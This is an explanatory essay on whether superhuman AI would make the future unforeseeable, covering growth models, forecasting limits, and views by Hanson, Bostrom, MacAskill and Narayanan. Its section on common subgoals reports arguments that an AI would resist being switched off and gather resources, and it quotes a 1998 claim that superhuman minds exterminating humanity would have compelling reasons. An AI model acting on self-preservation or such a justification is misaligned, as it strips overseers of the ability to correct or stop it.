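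where Y is output, s measures investment and δ covers steady losses or gains. If B were zero, growth would be exponential apart from the shocks. If B were 1, it would follow the hyperbola. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and the curve still reaches infinity on a finite date.

He explains the acceleration with a small example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each of the four rises from two units to six. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36. Ideas cause the speed-up because everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a tractor or a field.

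Roodman included the random shocks partly in the hope that infinity would become merely possible. Instead, starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a chance of only about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes. The median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data give other medians:

| Data used | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
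| The same, starting 1 million years BCE | 2041 |
| The same long series, with a value for every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| An alternative series by the economist Brad De Long, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population only | 2175 |

The 95% range around 2047 does not cover all of this spread, because it was calculated as if the model's form were correct. When Roodman applied the model to output per person, it fit so poorly that the typical simulated path had exploded by 6600 BCE.

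The preferred series gives a date of 2031 if it ends in 2000 and 2047 if it ends in 2019, so nineteen more years of data moved the date sixteen years later. One such comparison proves little, but it fits Roodman's finding that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the earlier record would suggest. The model also underpredicted growth around the industrial revolution. When Roodman fitted it only to data from before 1820, actual output in 1820 was as high as the top 5% of the simulated paths.

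Roodman doesn't believe output can become infinite, because new inventions take time to spread, people change their behaviour, and the Earth receives a limited flow of usable energy. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the long-run record suggests instability, and that AI is the most plausible cause of any new explosion in growth. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, likewise treats its predicted singularity, in 2052 give or take ten years, as a transition to a new kind of behaviour.

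This is a singularity in Vinge's sense, a point where a simple model stops working. It gives the pace view some support, since the same long acceleration could end in a boom or a collapse, and people cannot use the fitted curve to predict which. But the failure of one curve does not rule out other ways of forecasting. Demographers who study births and deaths directly could keep making forecasts when the 1960 formula broke down.

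### Whether the curve has a special point

In the 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objected that the singularity is an illusion produced by charts. On an ordinary graph of exponential growth, the latest stretch looks almost vertical and everything before it looks flat. If the graph is extended by ten years, the stretch that looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the end. This happens because an exponential multiplies by the same factor in every ten-year period, so rescaling the axis makes any period look like any other. Kelly called the singularity a "traveling mirage" that moves along with the observer.

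Kurzweil agreed that an exponential is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but he answered that a doubling matters more at some sizes than at others, even though it looks the same on a logarithmic chart. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. A decade later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and it changed the world.

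This answer works, but it makes the special point depend on something outside the curve. Ten million nodes matter because of how many people there are to connect. Similarly, a doubling time matters to forecasters when it becomes shorter than the time they need to notice a change and revise their models. A constant doubling time never crosses that threshold, so Kelly's objection holds in that case.

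The objection does not apply to hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity on the same date however the axes are drawn. Observers in different centuries should calculate roughly the same date. Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Charlemagne, with the formula and the population evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. A pure exponential has no such date to predict. But the date exists only if growth follows the hyperbolic curve to the end. Population departed from the curve, and no physical quantity could follow it all the way to infinity.

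The argument would reverse if an economy grew along an S-curve, which rises quickly and then flattens, because doublings would eventually take longer and the prediction horizon would move further away. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* claims that there are only S-curves in nature and no exponentials. Forecasters may not know which kind of growth they are seeing, since the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential.

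A reader raised a different difficulty after Kelly reposted the essay in early 2026. A phase transition, such as water freezing, can happen suddenly while the temperature changes smoothly. The reader argued that the singularity had always been about this sort of reorganisation and never about speed. In a reply that appears to be his own, Kelly agreed and admitted he had confused the two. If that is right, society could still reach a special point even if the growth curve has none. But anyone who expects such a transition has to say what would cause it, which again raises the question of a trigger event.

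### A horizon that recedes

Sailors never reach the horizon because it moves with them. Lorrey made this point about superhuman intelligence in 1998, and it applies more simply to the speed of change. If forecasters can always see 20 years ahead, every date eventually comes into view. For example, 2060 is hidden in 2030 but visible in 2040. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post about Kurzweil's singularity, adds that a black hole's horizon resembles a singularity to an observer at a fixed point outside, but someone falling in always sees it still further down.

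Kelly thought people would not notice even a great transition while it was happening. He retold a friend's story about a group around a campfire 100,000 years ago. One of them excitedly announces that they are talking in words, and the others don't understand what he means. Language changed human life profoundly, but Kelly thought the people acquiring it experienced only a gradual improvement.

Altman's essay of June 2025 is the best-known recent statement of this position. In it, Altman declared humanity past the event horizon but added that life so far was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He wrote that wonders become routine and people then expect them as a minimum, and that technological progress is one smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He expected people in the 2030s still to love their families and swim in lakes.

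One could object that the essay's evidence comes from the slow part of the process. Altman noted that in 2025 robots were not yet walking the streets and people still died of disease. He also described feedback loops that could speed up change, such as AI doing ten years of research in one year or even a month, and robots building more robots. If these loops worked, the doubling time would fall, and people's experience of adapting to slower change would be a weak guide to how they would adapt to faster change.

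Altman also treats being able to adapt to a change as much the same as being ready for it. He asks readers to remember 2020 and how a forecast of something close to human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded then, and argues that the years in between felt manageable. But if most people in 2020 would have dismissed an accurate description of 2025, their prediction horizon for this technology was shorter than five years, even if the change felt smooth.

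## The view that forecasts grow less certain but do not stop

Several commentators in Hanson's 1998 discussion expected superhuman minds but denied that such minds would make the future impossible to foresee. They thought forecasts would become less accurate, perhaps much less, but would still be better than guessing.

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and pointed out that few useful predictions are certain. Predicting means giving unequal probabilities to different possible futures. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure who would win, but the evidence justified giving Bill Clinton a very high probability of beating Bob Dole.

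Total unpredictability after the trigger event is an extreme claim, because it means that nobody can do even slightly better than giving every possible outcome the same probability. Yudkowsky used a chess example to show that such a forecast can be honest and still useless. A spectator who knows nothing about chess gives each of a player's 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37. These probabilities are accurate in the sense that events given a chance of 1 in 37 happen about one time in 37. But anyone who suspects that the player won't throw away a queen can do slightly better.

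If every possible future is given an equal probability, the chance of any outcome also depends on how the futures are listed. Human survival gets one half if the list is "humans survive" and "humans die out", but two thirds if survival is split into a richer and a poorer version. Someone who thinks the future can't be foreseen past the event could refuse to give any probabilities, but people who have to decide whether to build a superhuman mind will act as if some outcomes were more likely than others.

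Nielsen also questioned whether superhuman machines would take over every area that people care about controlling. He noted that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly live in different niches. If the machines occupied a niche that people hardly use, much of human life could stay as predictable as it is now. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, but he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might be left in our part of the universe.

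### Fog instead of a wall

Hanson wrote that he saw no sharp horizon, only vision that fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual". In such a fog, forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, and the trigger event makes accuracy fall faster. With a sharp horizon, a forecaster's accuracy would drop at the event to that of someone with no special knowledge. Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind might make the future somewhat harder to foresee. Even if this left as much hidden as a sharp horizon would, forecasters could still hope to see further by studying harder.

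Hanson's main target was Vinge's comparison of people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. The comparison assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that none can understand another far above it. Hanson argued that theories of language, logic and computation instead support a sharp division between general systems and restricted ones. A general system can express a vast range of claims and eventually compute a vast range of results. A goldfish has a few specific skills and apparently cannot think abstractly, so it could not understand people even if they were only slightly cleverer. Humans can think abstractly and already have several sciences of the mind, so Hanson saw little reason to believe that a superhuman mind could not be explained to them.

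Damien Sullivan made a similar argument with computers. A machine with 16 megabytes of memory can do far more than one with 4 kilobytes, but both are computers, whereas a wristwatch is not. Sullivan thought superhuman minds would differ from human minds much as the larger computer differs from the smaller one. He saw no evidence for a second gap, above humans, as large as the one between a watch and a computer.

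The computer example also shows a limit of the argument. With enough external storage, the small machine could in principle run the large machine's programs, but it might take so long that the results would be worthless. Hanson answered that individuals have limits on the complexity they can handle, while humanity as a whole does not, since groups already manage systems that no member fully understands, though a group can also be too slow.

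Understanding something is different from foreseeing it, as Nielsen warned. Meteorologists understand how air moves but can't say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year. Hanson's reply therefore works best against Vinge's claim that people could never grasp superhuman discoveries. To show that people can forecast past the trigger event, critics need to find something people can know beforehand that will still be true afterwards.

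### What no mind can do

Nielsen's candidates were the limits set by physics and mathematics. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send a message into the past. Physicists have strong reasons to think this is impossible, so they can predict that no superhuman mind will do it, even without knowing what machines it might build.

People can also discover limits without doing new experiments. In 1982, researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof relied on facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s, so someone could have found this limit on all future technology more than half a century earlier.

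Computer science provides another example in the Succinct Circuit Value problem, where the task is to find the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. A description a few hundred symbols long can specify a circuit with more components than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some of these circuits have shortcuts, but mathematicians have proved that no program on an ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen wrote that the proof covers quantum computers too, though that result is widely expected and has not yet been proved.

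Vinge had once suggested that, after the singularity, people might attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. He conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that nobody could attain.

Forecasters can also use physical laws to work out what would follow if superhuman minds did a particular thing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, forecasts that if nuclear fusion on Earth produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on it, the waste heat alone would raise the planet's temperature by tens of degrees.

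A short calculation shows why. A planet warms until it radiates energy as fast as it receives it, and the rate at which it radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth absorbs about 0.7 of the sunlight that reaches it and radiates as if it were at about 255 kelvin, or −18°C. Heat from fusion would raise the total from 0.7 to 1.2 times the incoming sunlight, a factor of 1.71. The fourth root of 1.71 is about 1.14, so the new temperature would be roughly 292 kelvin, or 37 degrees warmer. A better fusion reactor would not change this result, but moving the industry into space would.

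The weakness of such forecasts is that they rule out some futures without showing which of the rest are likely. The heat calculation gives no reason to think that anyone will build so many reactors. Nielsen admitted that the limits he had described were "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure how much people could say about future political and economic institutions.

### What competition would force

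Economists try to predict how institutions will behave by asking what competition would reward. A bakery that charges twice as much as its neighbours for the same bread will probably close, whatever its owner's reasons for the price. If superhuman minds also compete for customers and resources, a forecaster may be able to predict some of their behaviour without knowing how they think.

Hanson applied this method in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An em, or upload, is a human brain scanned and run as software. He assumed that cheap ems would arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, then used standard results from physics, computer science and economics to work out what their society would be like, not what he wanted it to be. The publisher presented the book as a reply to people who say that nobody can know the future after such a disruptive technology.

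Hanson's prediction about wages is an example of the method. When companies need more lawyers today, pay rises because training another lawyer takes years, but an em lawyer could be copied in moments. As long as the wage was higher than the cost of the computer, energy and space that a copy needed, someone could profit by making another. Hanson concluded that copying would continue until most ems earned little more than that cost. Because employers would copy the most productive workers, he expected most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand humans.

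Hanson expected ems who worked together to live close together in dense cities, because distance would delay their conversations. He thought a typical em might run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. At that speed, the 3.3 milliseconds light takes to travel 1,000 kilometres would feel like 3.3 seconds. He also expected the world economy to double every few weeks, and humans, having lost most of their jobs, to live on their investments. He thought the age of ems might last only one or two calendar years, and he did not claim to know what would come after it.

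Some critics accepted much of Hanson's economics but disagreed with him about what ems would be like. The economist Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, argued that buyers would want extremely docile ems, so ems would behave much more like obedient machines than Hanson expected. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that competition would leave ems so recognisably human. These disagreements matter because Hanson's social forecasts depend on human psychology. If makers can edit an em's personality cheaply, a forecaster needs to know which edits are possible and which would sell.

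The book also describes a fairly favourable case for forecasters. A fast copy of a human mind is only weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, so Hanson could draw on what people know about humans. He could not do this for a mind qualitatively better than a human one. Even then, the forecast of falling wages might hold, since it requires only cheap copying and competition, but a government could prevent the fall by limiting copying.

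Bostrom noted a related difficulty in 1998. He thought economic rationality would make some behaviour predictable if several independent agents were competing, but he suspected there might be only one. An agent with no rivals would not have to do what competition rewards, so a forecaster would need to know its goals.

### Predicting the result without the moves

A novice who expects to lose to a chess grandmaster can put a number on that expectation. Chess ratings use a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

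E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

As the difference in skill between two players grows, the stronger player's moves become harder to guess, but the result becomes easier to predict. Even a weaker player who had a 50% chance of guessing each of the opponent's moves would get all 40 moves of a game right only about once in a trillion games. Yet with a rating gap of 800 points, the same player can be almost sure of losing.

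In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explained how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. He could predict that the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov would win a game because he knew Kasparov was trying to win and trusted his ability to do so. He compared this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict each turn but is confident of reaching the airport. That confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants to get there and can find the way.

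Yudkowsky imagined a second opponent to show that purpose makes the difference. This opponent is a computer that picks its moves at random, giving each legal move the probability that Yudkowsky thinks Kasparov would make it. Before each move, Yudkowsky's forecast is the same whether he faces the computer or the real Kasparov. Yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, whereas Kasparov has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

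The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) claimed to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. His formal argument resembles the informal one that you would have to be as smart as such a mind to predict it. His claim is only about specific actions, so it is compatible with a confident forecast of the result, just as someone can expect the stronger chess player to win without being able to predict the moves.

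But chess differs from the world in ways that matter for forecasting. Both players know the goal. The rules are complete, so a stronger player can't win by discovering a new kind of move. And the game can end in only three ways. A superhuman mind might have goals nobody else knows, exploit physical effects nobody else has discovered, and produce outcomes nobody else has thought of.

### The track hypothesis

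In his "track hypothesis" of 1998, Bostrom tried to predict what goals superhuman minds would have. He started from the premise that people will create or become the first such minds. He argued that unless the creators make a serious mistake, the new minds will share their creators' values and keep them, since becoming more intelligent is no reason to abandon one's most basic goals. A mind with very advanced technology could then shape the world to fit those values.

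Under this hypothesis, the future has a limited number of "tracks", one for each set of values that influential people might plausibly hold when the first superhuman mind is created. Each track leads to the state of the world that best satisfies those values. A forecaster who can't tell which track the world will follow may still be able to list the plausible ones and give each a probability. The people who build the first mind also have to choose a track.

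Bostrom pointed out two problems with this approach. First, even if people knew the dominant value, they might be unable to work out what would satisfy it, which is harder than recognising checkmate in chess. If a mind wanted to create as much pleasure as possible, for example, nobody today could say how it would arrange the matter in the universe. Second, people might know in the abstract what the future would contain but be unable to imagine living in it. Bostrom thought superhuman minds could be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, while much of their behaviour remained predictable.

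The more serious problem is that people may not know the mind's goals, which would make much of the future impossible to foresee again. Suppose a mind has a 99% chance of achieving whatever it wants. If a forecaster is sure of its goal, the expected outcome has a probability of 0.99. If ten different goals seem equally likely, each outcome has a probability of about 0.1. If a million goals seem equally likely, the forecaster knows almost nothing about the outcome, however capable the mind is.

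Bostrom acknowledged that creators might give a mind unintended goals. He imagined a superhuman mind whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, and thought this implausible mainly because nobody would want to build one. But if builders don't know how to give such minds the goals they intend, knowing the builders' values is of little help in predicting what the minds will do. Prediction would also be harder if several builders had different values, because the result might be a compromise or a war that none of them wanted.

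### Subgoals that suit almost any goal

A forecaster who doesn't know a mind's final goal may still be able to predict some of its steps. Someone who plans to open a restaurant and someone who plans to sail around the world will both need money. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that many different goals would give an advanced AI system the same reasons to protect itself, gain resources, improve its own abilities and keep its goals from being changed. He argued that a robot built to play chess, for example, would resist being switched off unless its designers took precautions, because it can't win games while it is off.

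Bostrom developed a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and combined it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If that claim is right, a forecaster can't infer a mind's final goals from its intelligence, so common subgoals become more important for prediction.

Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is one of the nine it can reach only by staying on. A forecaster who doesn't know the machine's goal can therefore still predict, with 90% confidence, that it will avoid being switched off.

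But designers don't choose goals at random. They could try to build a machine that prefers to switch off when asked, and such a machine would be among the remaining 10%. A machine whose only goal is to finish a small task within the next minute would also have little reason to gather resources for later. The argument is most convincing for minds with ambitious, long-term goals that their makers did not choose carefully.

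Forecasters cannot infer much about methods from common subgoals, either. Bostrom warned in the 2012 paper that a mind might pursue resources or safety in ways we had not thought of. A forecaster might correctly predict that it would gather energy without knowing whether it would buy power stations, build something in orbit or use a source that physicists have yet to discover.

Bostrom's boldest forecast of 1998 fits this pattern. He expected a superhuman mind to start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The Sun could supply the energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes an estimate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output. Most final goals are easier to achieve with more matter and energy, so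 minds with very different goals would have a reason to expand.

Astronomers have seen no such wave from anywhere else. Vinge had suggested that older civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom rejected this explanation because even a very strange mind would probably use resources on a scale that others could notice. If he was right, the lack of such a wave suggests that superhuman minds are rare or have arisen too far away for us to see. Such minds may also exist without expanding, in which case his forecast is wrong.

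### The cost of believing in a wall

Bostrom also had a practical objection. If people could know nothing about the world after the trigger event, they could not tell whether an action taken today would make that world better or worse, so they would have no reason to try to bring about a good outcome. He thought it unfortunate that some writers had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because this tended to create "a mental block".

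Anders Sandberg, whom Broderick quoted in the same discussion, complained that many conversations stopped as soon as someone declared the world after the event unpredictable, much as a believer might end an argument by calling something God's will. The idea also left many people feeling helpless. Hanson added that Vinge's fans regularly scolded others for trying to analyse what might come afterwards, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

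In his own 1998 contribution, Yudkowsky answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He argued that superhuman minds would be better than people at working out what is good, and that giving them arbitrary goals would be a hideously bad idea. He wrote that if they exterminated humanity, they would have compelling reasons. On this view, the makers of the first superhuman mind have little to decide except how soon to build it. By the time he wrote *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considered it his life's work to understand how people could know where a mind would steer the future without knowing its actions.

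The practical objection does not prove that the wall isn't there, because a belief can discourage people and still be true. Even with a wall, people would have some reason to act, since they could try to delay the trigger event and keep the world they know for longer. But they could not compare one way of building a superhuman mind with another. Even weak evidence that some goals or institutions lead to better outcomes would make that comparison possible, and the stakes may be high enough to make such evidence worth using.

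### What people can prepare in advance

MacAskill and Moorhouse take a position between confident forecasting and the view that one event could make the future impossible to foresee. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they ask what people could usefully do beforehand.

To show what this would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. If people also thought and acted ten times faster, history would play out the same way in less time. The danger comes from technology speeding up while human decisions don't. They compare this to living through the real century awake for only an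 hour and 40 minutes a day.

They accept much of the event horizon idea. Their list of likely challenges leaves out technologies that nobody has imagined, which they say might be most new technologies, and they consider new concepts even harder to predict. In their compressed century, someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next ten years would still have missed many of the most important developments. But that person could have prepared in some ways, and they think people today can too.

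One objection is that preparation is pointless even if forecasting is possible. If superhuman AI has bad goals, it will take over, and if it has good ones, it can solve the remaining problems better than people could. The only useful preparation would then be to get its goals right. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this objection for some problems. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, for example, paying people to search for more drug candidates by hand today has limited value. They would leave most work on nanotechnology until later because they expect the technology to arrive late in the process. They still want a few people to develop expertise in it.

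Other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country or a company. It would then probably control the more capable systems that came later, so others could not use those systems to restore the balance of power.

Some opportunities will also have disappeared by then. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules could affect how many drones armies build in future. Countries may reach major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and leaders need time to learn about a subject before making decisions about it. People can make these preparations without a detailed picture of the later world, as long as they reasonably believe that certain decisions will come up and that there will be little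 time to make them.

People can also try to get help from AI sooner, by collecting the data it would need or by removing rules that prevent officials from using it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to make better forecasts than the best human forecasters. If they are right, people might be able to forecast further ahead after the trigger event than before it, provided they had reason to trust the systems' answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest deliberately postponing some decisions. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until they have had time to consider, with AI's help, how to govern what follows.

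Ignorance of the future can make preparation easier. Suppose the United States and China are both racing to build superhuman AI, and neither knows who will win. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. The average share is the same, but the first 20% is probably worth more to a country than the last 20%. If value rises with the square root of the share, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble only 0.2. Both sides therefore have a reason to sign a binding agreement to share the benefits before the winner is known, since a country that had already won would no longer have this incentive.

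## The view that no single event changes everything at once

The event horizon thesis is that the future becomes impossible to foresee at a single moment, when the first superhuman mind arrives. Some people who expect such minds doubt that this moment would matter so much. They point out that powerful technologies have usually taken decades to change how most people live, and they expect a superhuman mind to change society gradually too. People could then correct their forecasts as they watched the change happen.

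### More's Surge

In Hanson's 1998 discussion, the philosopher Max More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He looked forward to becoming superhuman himself and had no doubt that machines would one day match human intelligence. But he questioned the assumptions that superhuman intelligence would follow soon afterwards, almost automatically, and that it would then change everything within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

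Against the first assumption, More pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and have not yet raised it. Machines of the same ability might think faster than any one person, but a community of researchers can also work faster by dividing a problem among its members. He thought that speed would make no major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries. His comparison leaves out the advantage that researchers can edit a program overnight and test the result in the morning, which they can't do with a colleague's brain.

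More's answer to the second assumption would hold even if a superhuman mind appeared tomorrow. To change the world, the mind would need money and would have to work with people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than itself. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. If a new drug takes two years of thought and ten years of trials, a mind that does the thinking in a minute cuts the total only from twelve years to ten. The trials are a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

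According to More, the pace of change would depend on how many superhuman minds there were and how far they outperformed people. A few would make little difference to the economy. Millions working together would bring swift improvements, though he still expected the change to be continuous. The important exception was if advanced robotics and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build most objects atom by atom, arrived before the superhuman minds did, because physical change would otherwise take time.

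### The resistive term

A shorter comment in the same collection, apparently by the physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford, makes the point in mathematical terms: "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A resistive term represents something that opposes motion, like friction. Benford had in mind glitches, power failures and loss of support. He thought a small group might advance beyond everyone else's view, but most people would barely notice, and the group would still depend on them for physical power.

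The hyperbolic equation dN/dt = kN² shows how this works. Add a term that is negligible when N is small and grows faster than the rest of the equation:

dN/dt = kN² − cN³

Growth stops when the two terms are equal, at N = k/c. Suppose N starts at 1 and would reach infinity after 64 years without resistance, and c sets the ceiling at 100.

| Size of N | Years to reach it without resistance | Years to reach it with resistance |
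|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.0 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 57.6 | 59.1 |
| 50 | 62.7 | 65.7 |
| 90 | 63.3 | 67.6 |
| 1,000 | 63.9 | Never |

The infinity disappears, as Benford said it would. But N takes 59 years to grow from 1 to 10 and then less than nine years to go from 10 to 90. People living through that second period might find their old models as useless as if the curve had been heading for infinity.

Adding a resistive term also doesn't always keep N finite. If the resistance grows only in proportion to N and initially cancels half of the growth, N still reaches infinity, after 89 years instead of 64. Benford was right that something always stops a physical quantity from becoming infinite. But how large the quantity becomes first matters more to forecasters, and they can't determine that just from knowing that resistance exists.

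### Who gets the technology first

Resistance can also differ between groups. In the email debate, Hal Finney and colleagues considered what would happen if laboratories produced ideas faster than society could use them. Finney foresaw "social shear", with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back and others trying to hold society together. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could carry out, and that the rate at which people could absorb changes had long limited economic growth.

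Anders Sandberg asked whether technologies spread faster than new ones appear. If they do, latecomers can catch up; otherwise the gap keeps widening. His example was the mobile phone, which Swedes in the 1980s nicknamed the "yuppie's teddy bear" because almost only rich people had one. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one, and owning one was no longer a sign of status.

Sandberg also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything, because advanced projects need specialists from many fields. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. Superhuman software could make that group much smaller, since one company might run a thousand copies of a program and train each in a different speciality.

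### AI as normal technology

The fullest recent case for gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to reject the picture of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superhuman. A normal technology can still be a major one, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

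Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The last two make up diffusion, in which people adopt a technology and reorganise their lives and work around it.

| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Researchers build language models that can write code | AI improves more slowly at tasks whose results are hard to check |
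| Product development | Companies turn the models into coding tools | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn which uses work well | People need time to learn and to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Teams might make their own software instead of buying it | Organisations and laws have to change, which often requires many people to agree |

A July 2026 conference talk, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?*, explains why a capable model may not make a useful product. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks for a user) with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could give it those. Or it might fail at any task 30% of the time without warning, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose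 sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Adaptation is the slowest stage. Before electricity, a factory had one large steam engine that drove all its machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric generator, which didn't work well. Electricity became much more useful when they powered each machine separately and arranged the building around an assembly line. Narayanan says this took 40 years, because owners also had to change how they hired and trained workers, and governments had to pass new labour laws. He expects AI to need a couple of decades of similar changes, which he thinks have hardly begun.

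Progress in the laboratory is therefore poor evidence for or against this view. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some disappointed users became more sympathetic to the view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, called this reaction strange, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if it keeps improving rapidly. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough shouldn't count against the view. A better test would be whether whole industries reorganise around AI within a few years.

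Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI would leave people far behind. They argue that learning and tools limit what people can do more than biology does, so better AI makes people more capable too. Massive computation gives machines a decisive advantage in chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams with simple tools at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected early humans for skill at forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the limit they meant depends on data and training. If they are right about most kinds of work, people who use AI may never face the large gap in ability that Vinge's argument depends on.

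### What would prove them wrong

The hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as in Good's intelligence explosion. They gave it little space in 2025 because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the systems. For example, an AI system that redesigns itself still has to wait for the results of a clinical trial. But in a footnote to the guide, they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement.

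By July 2026 this exception had become part of the main argument. Narayanan told the conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He thought a laboratory could achieve recursive self-improvement without putting everyone out of work. The term might describe a program that automatically tries small changes and keeps the ones that help, which researchers have had for years, or a system that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers around the world.

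His team had begun to test where current systems stand between these extremes. It gave agents research problems that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers and the researchers could judge the results. The conclusion appears in the title of an August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* on their website. The evidence is limited to two case studies, and the word "yet" allows that agents may be able to do such research later.

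In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still held that human and organisational change would limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities would, but they now listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects on which society needs evidence.

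### Whether it has already happened

Damien Sullivan argued in his post to Finney and colleagues that companies already count as superhuman minds. If they do, society has absorbed them. He described the Western economy as an ocean of human minds that exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. People in it form large structures for a task and break them up afterwards, as they did to fight the Second World War and to reach the Moon. He argued that direct links between brains would transform individual lives, but for whole organisations they would mostly make an existing process more efficient. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has also placed the singularity in the past, identifying it with the industrial revolution.

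One definition of a singularity is a transition after which earlier models fail, and the industrial revolution fits it well. Someone who understood the farming economy of 1700 would have had a poor model of the factories and railways of 1900. The industrial revolution is therefore an example of the kind of transition Vinge had in mind, and it suggests that such transitions happen.

But the industrial revolution doesn't fit the event horizon thesis, because no superhuman mind set it off, unless companies and markets count as one. It also lasted for generations, and people living partway through could already see factories and steam engines. It therefore counts against the claim that only superhuman intelligence could make old models fail, and it doesn't support the idea of a boundary at one date.

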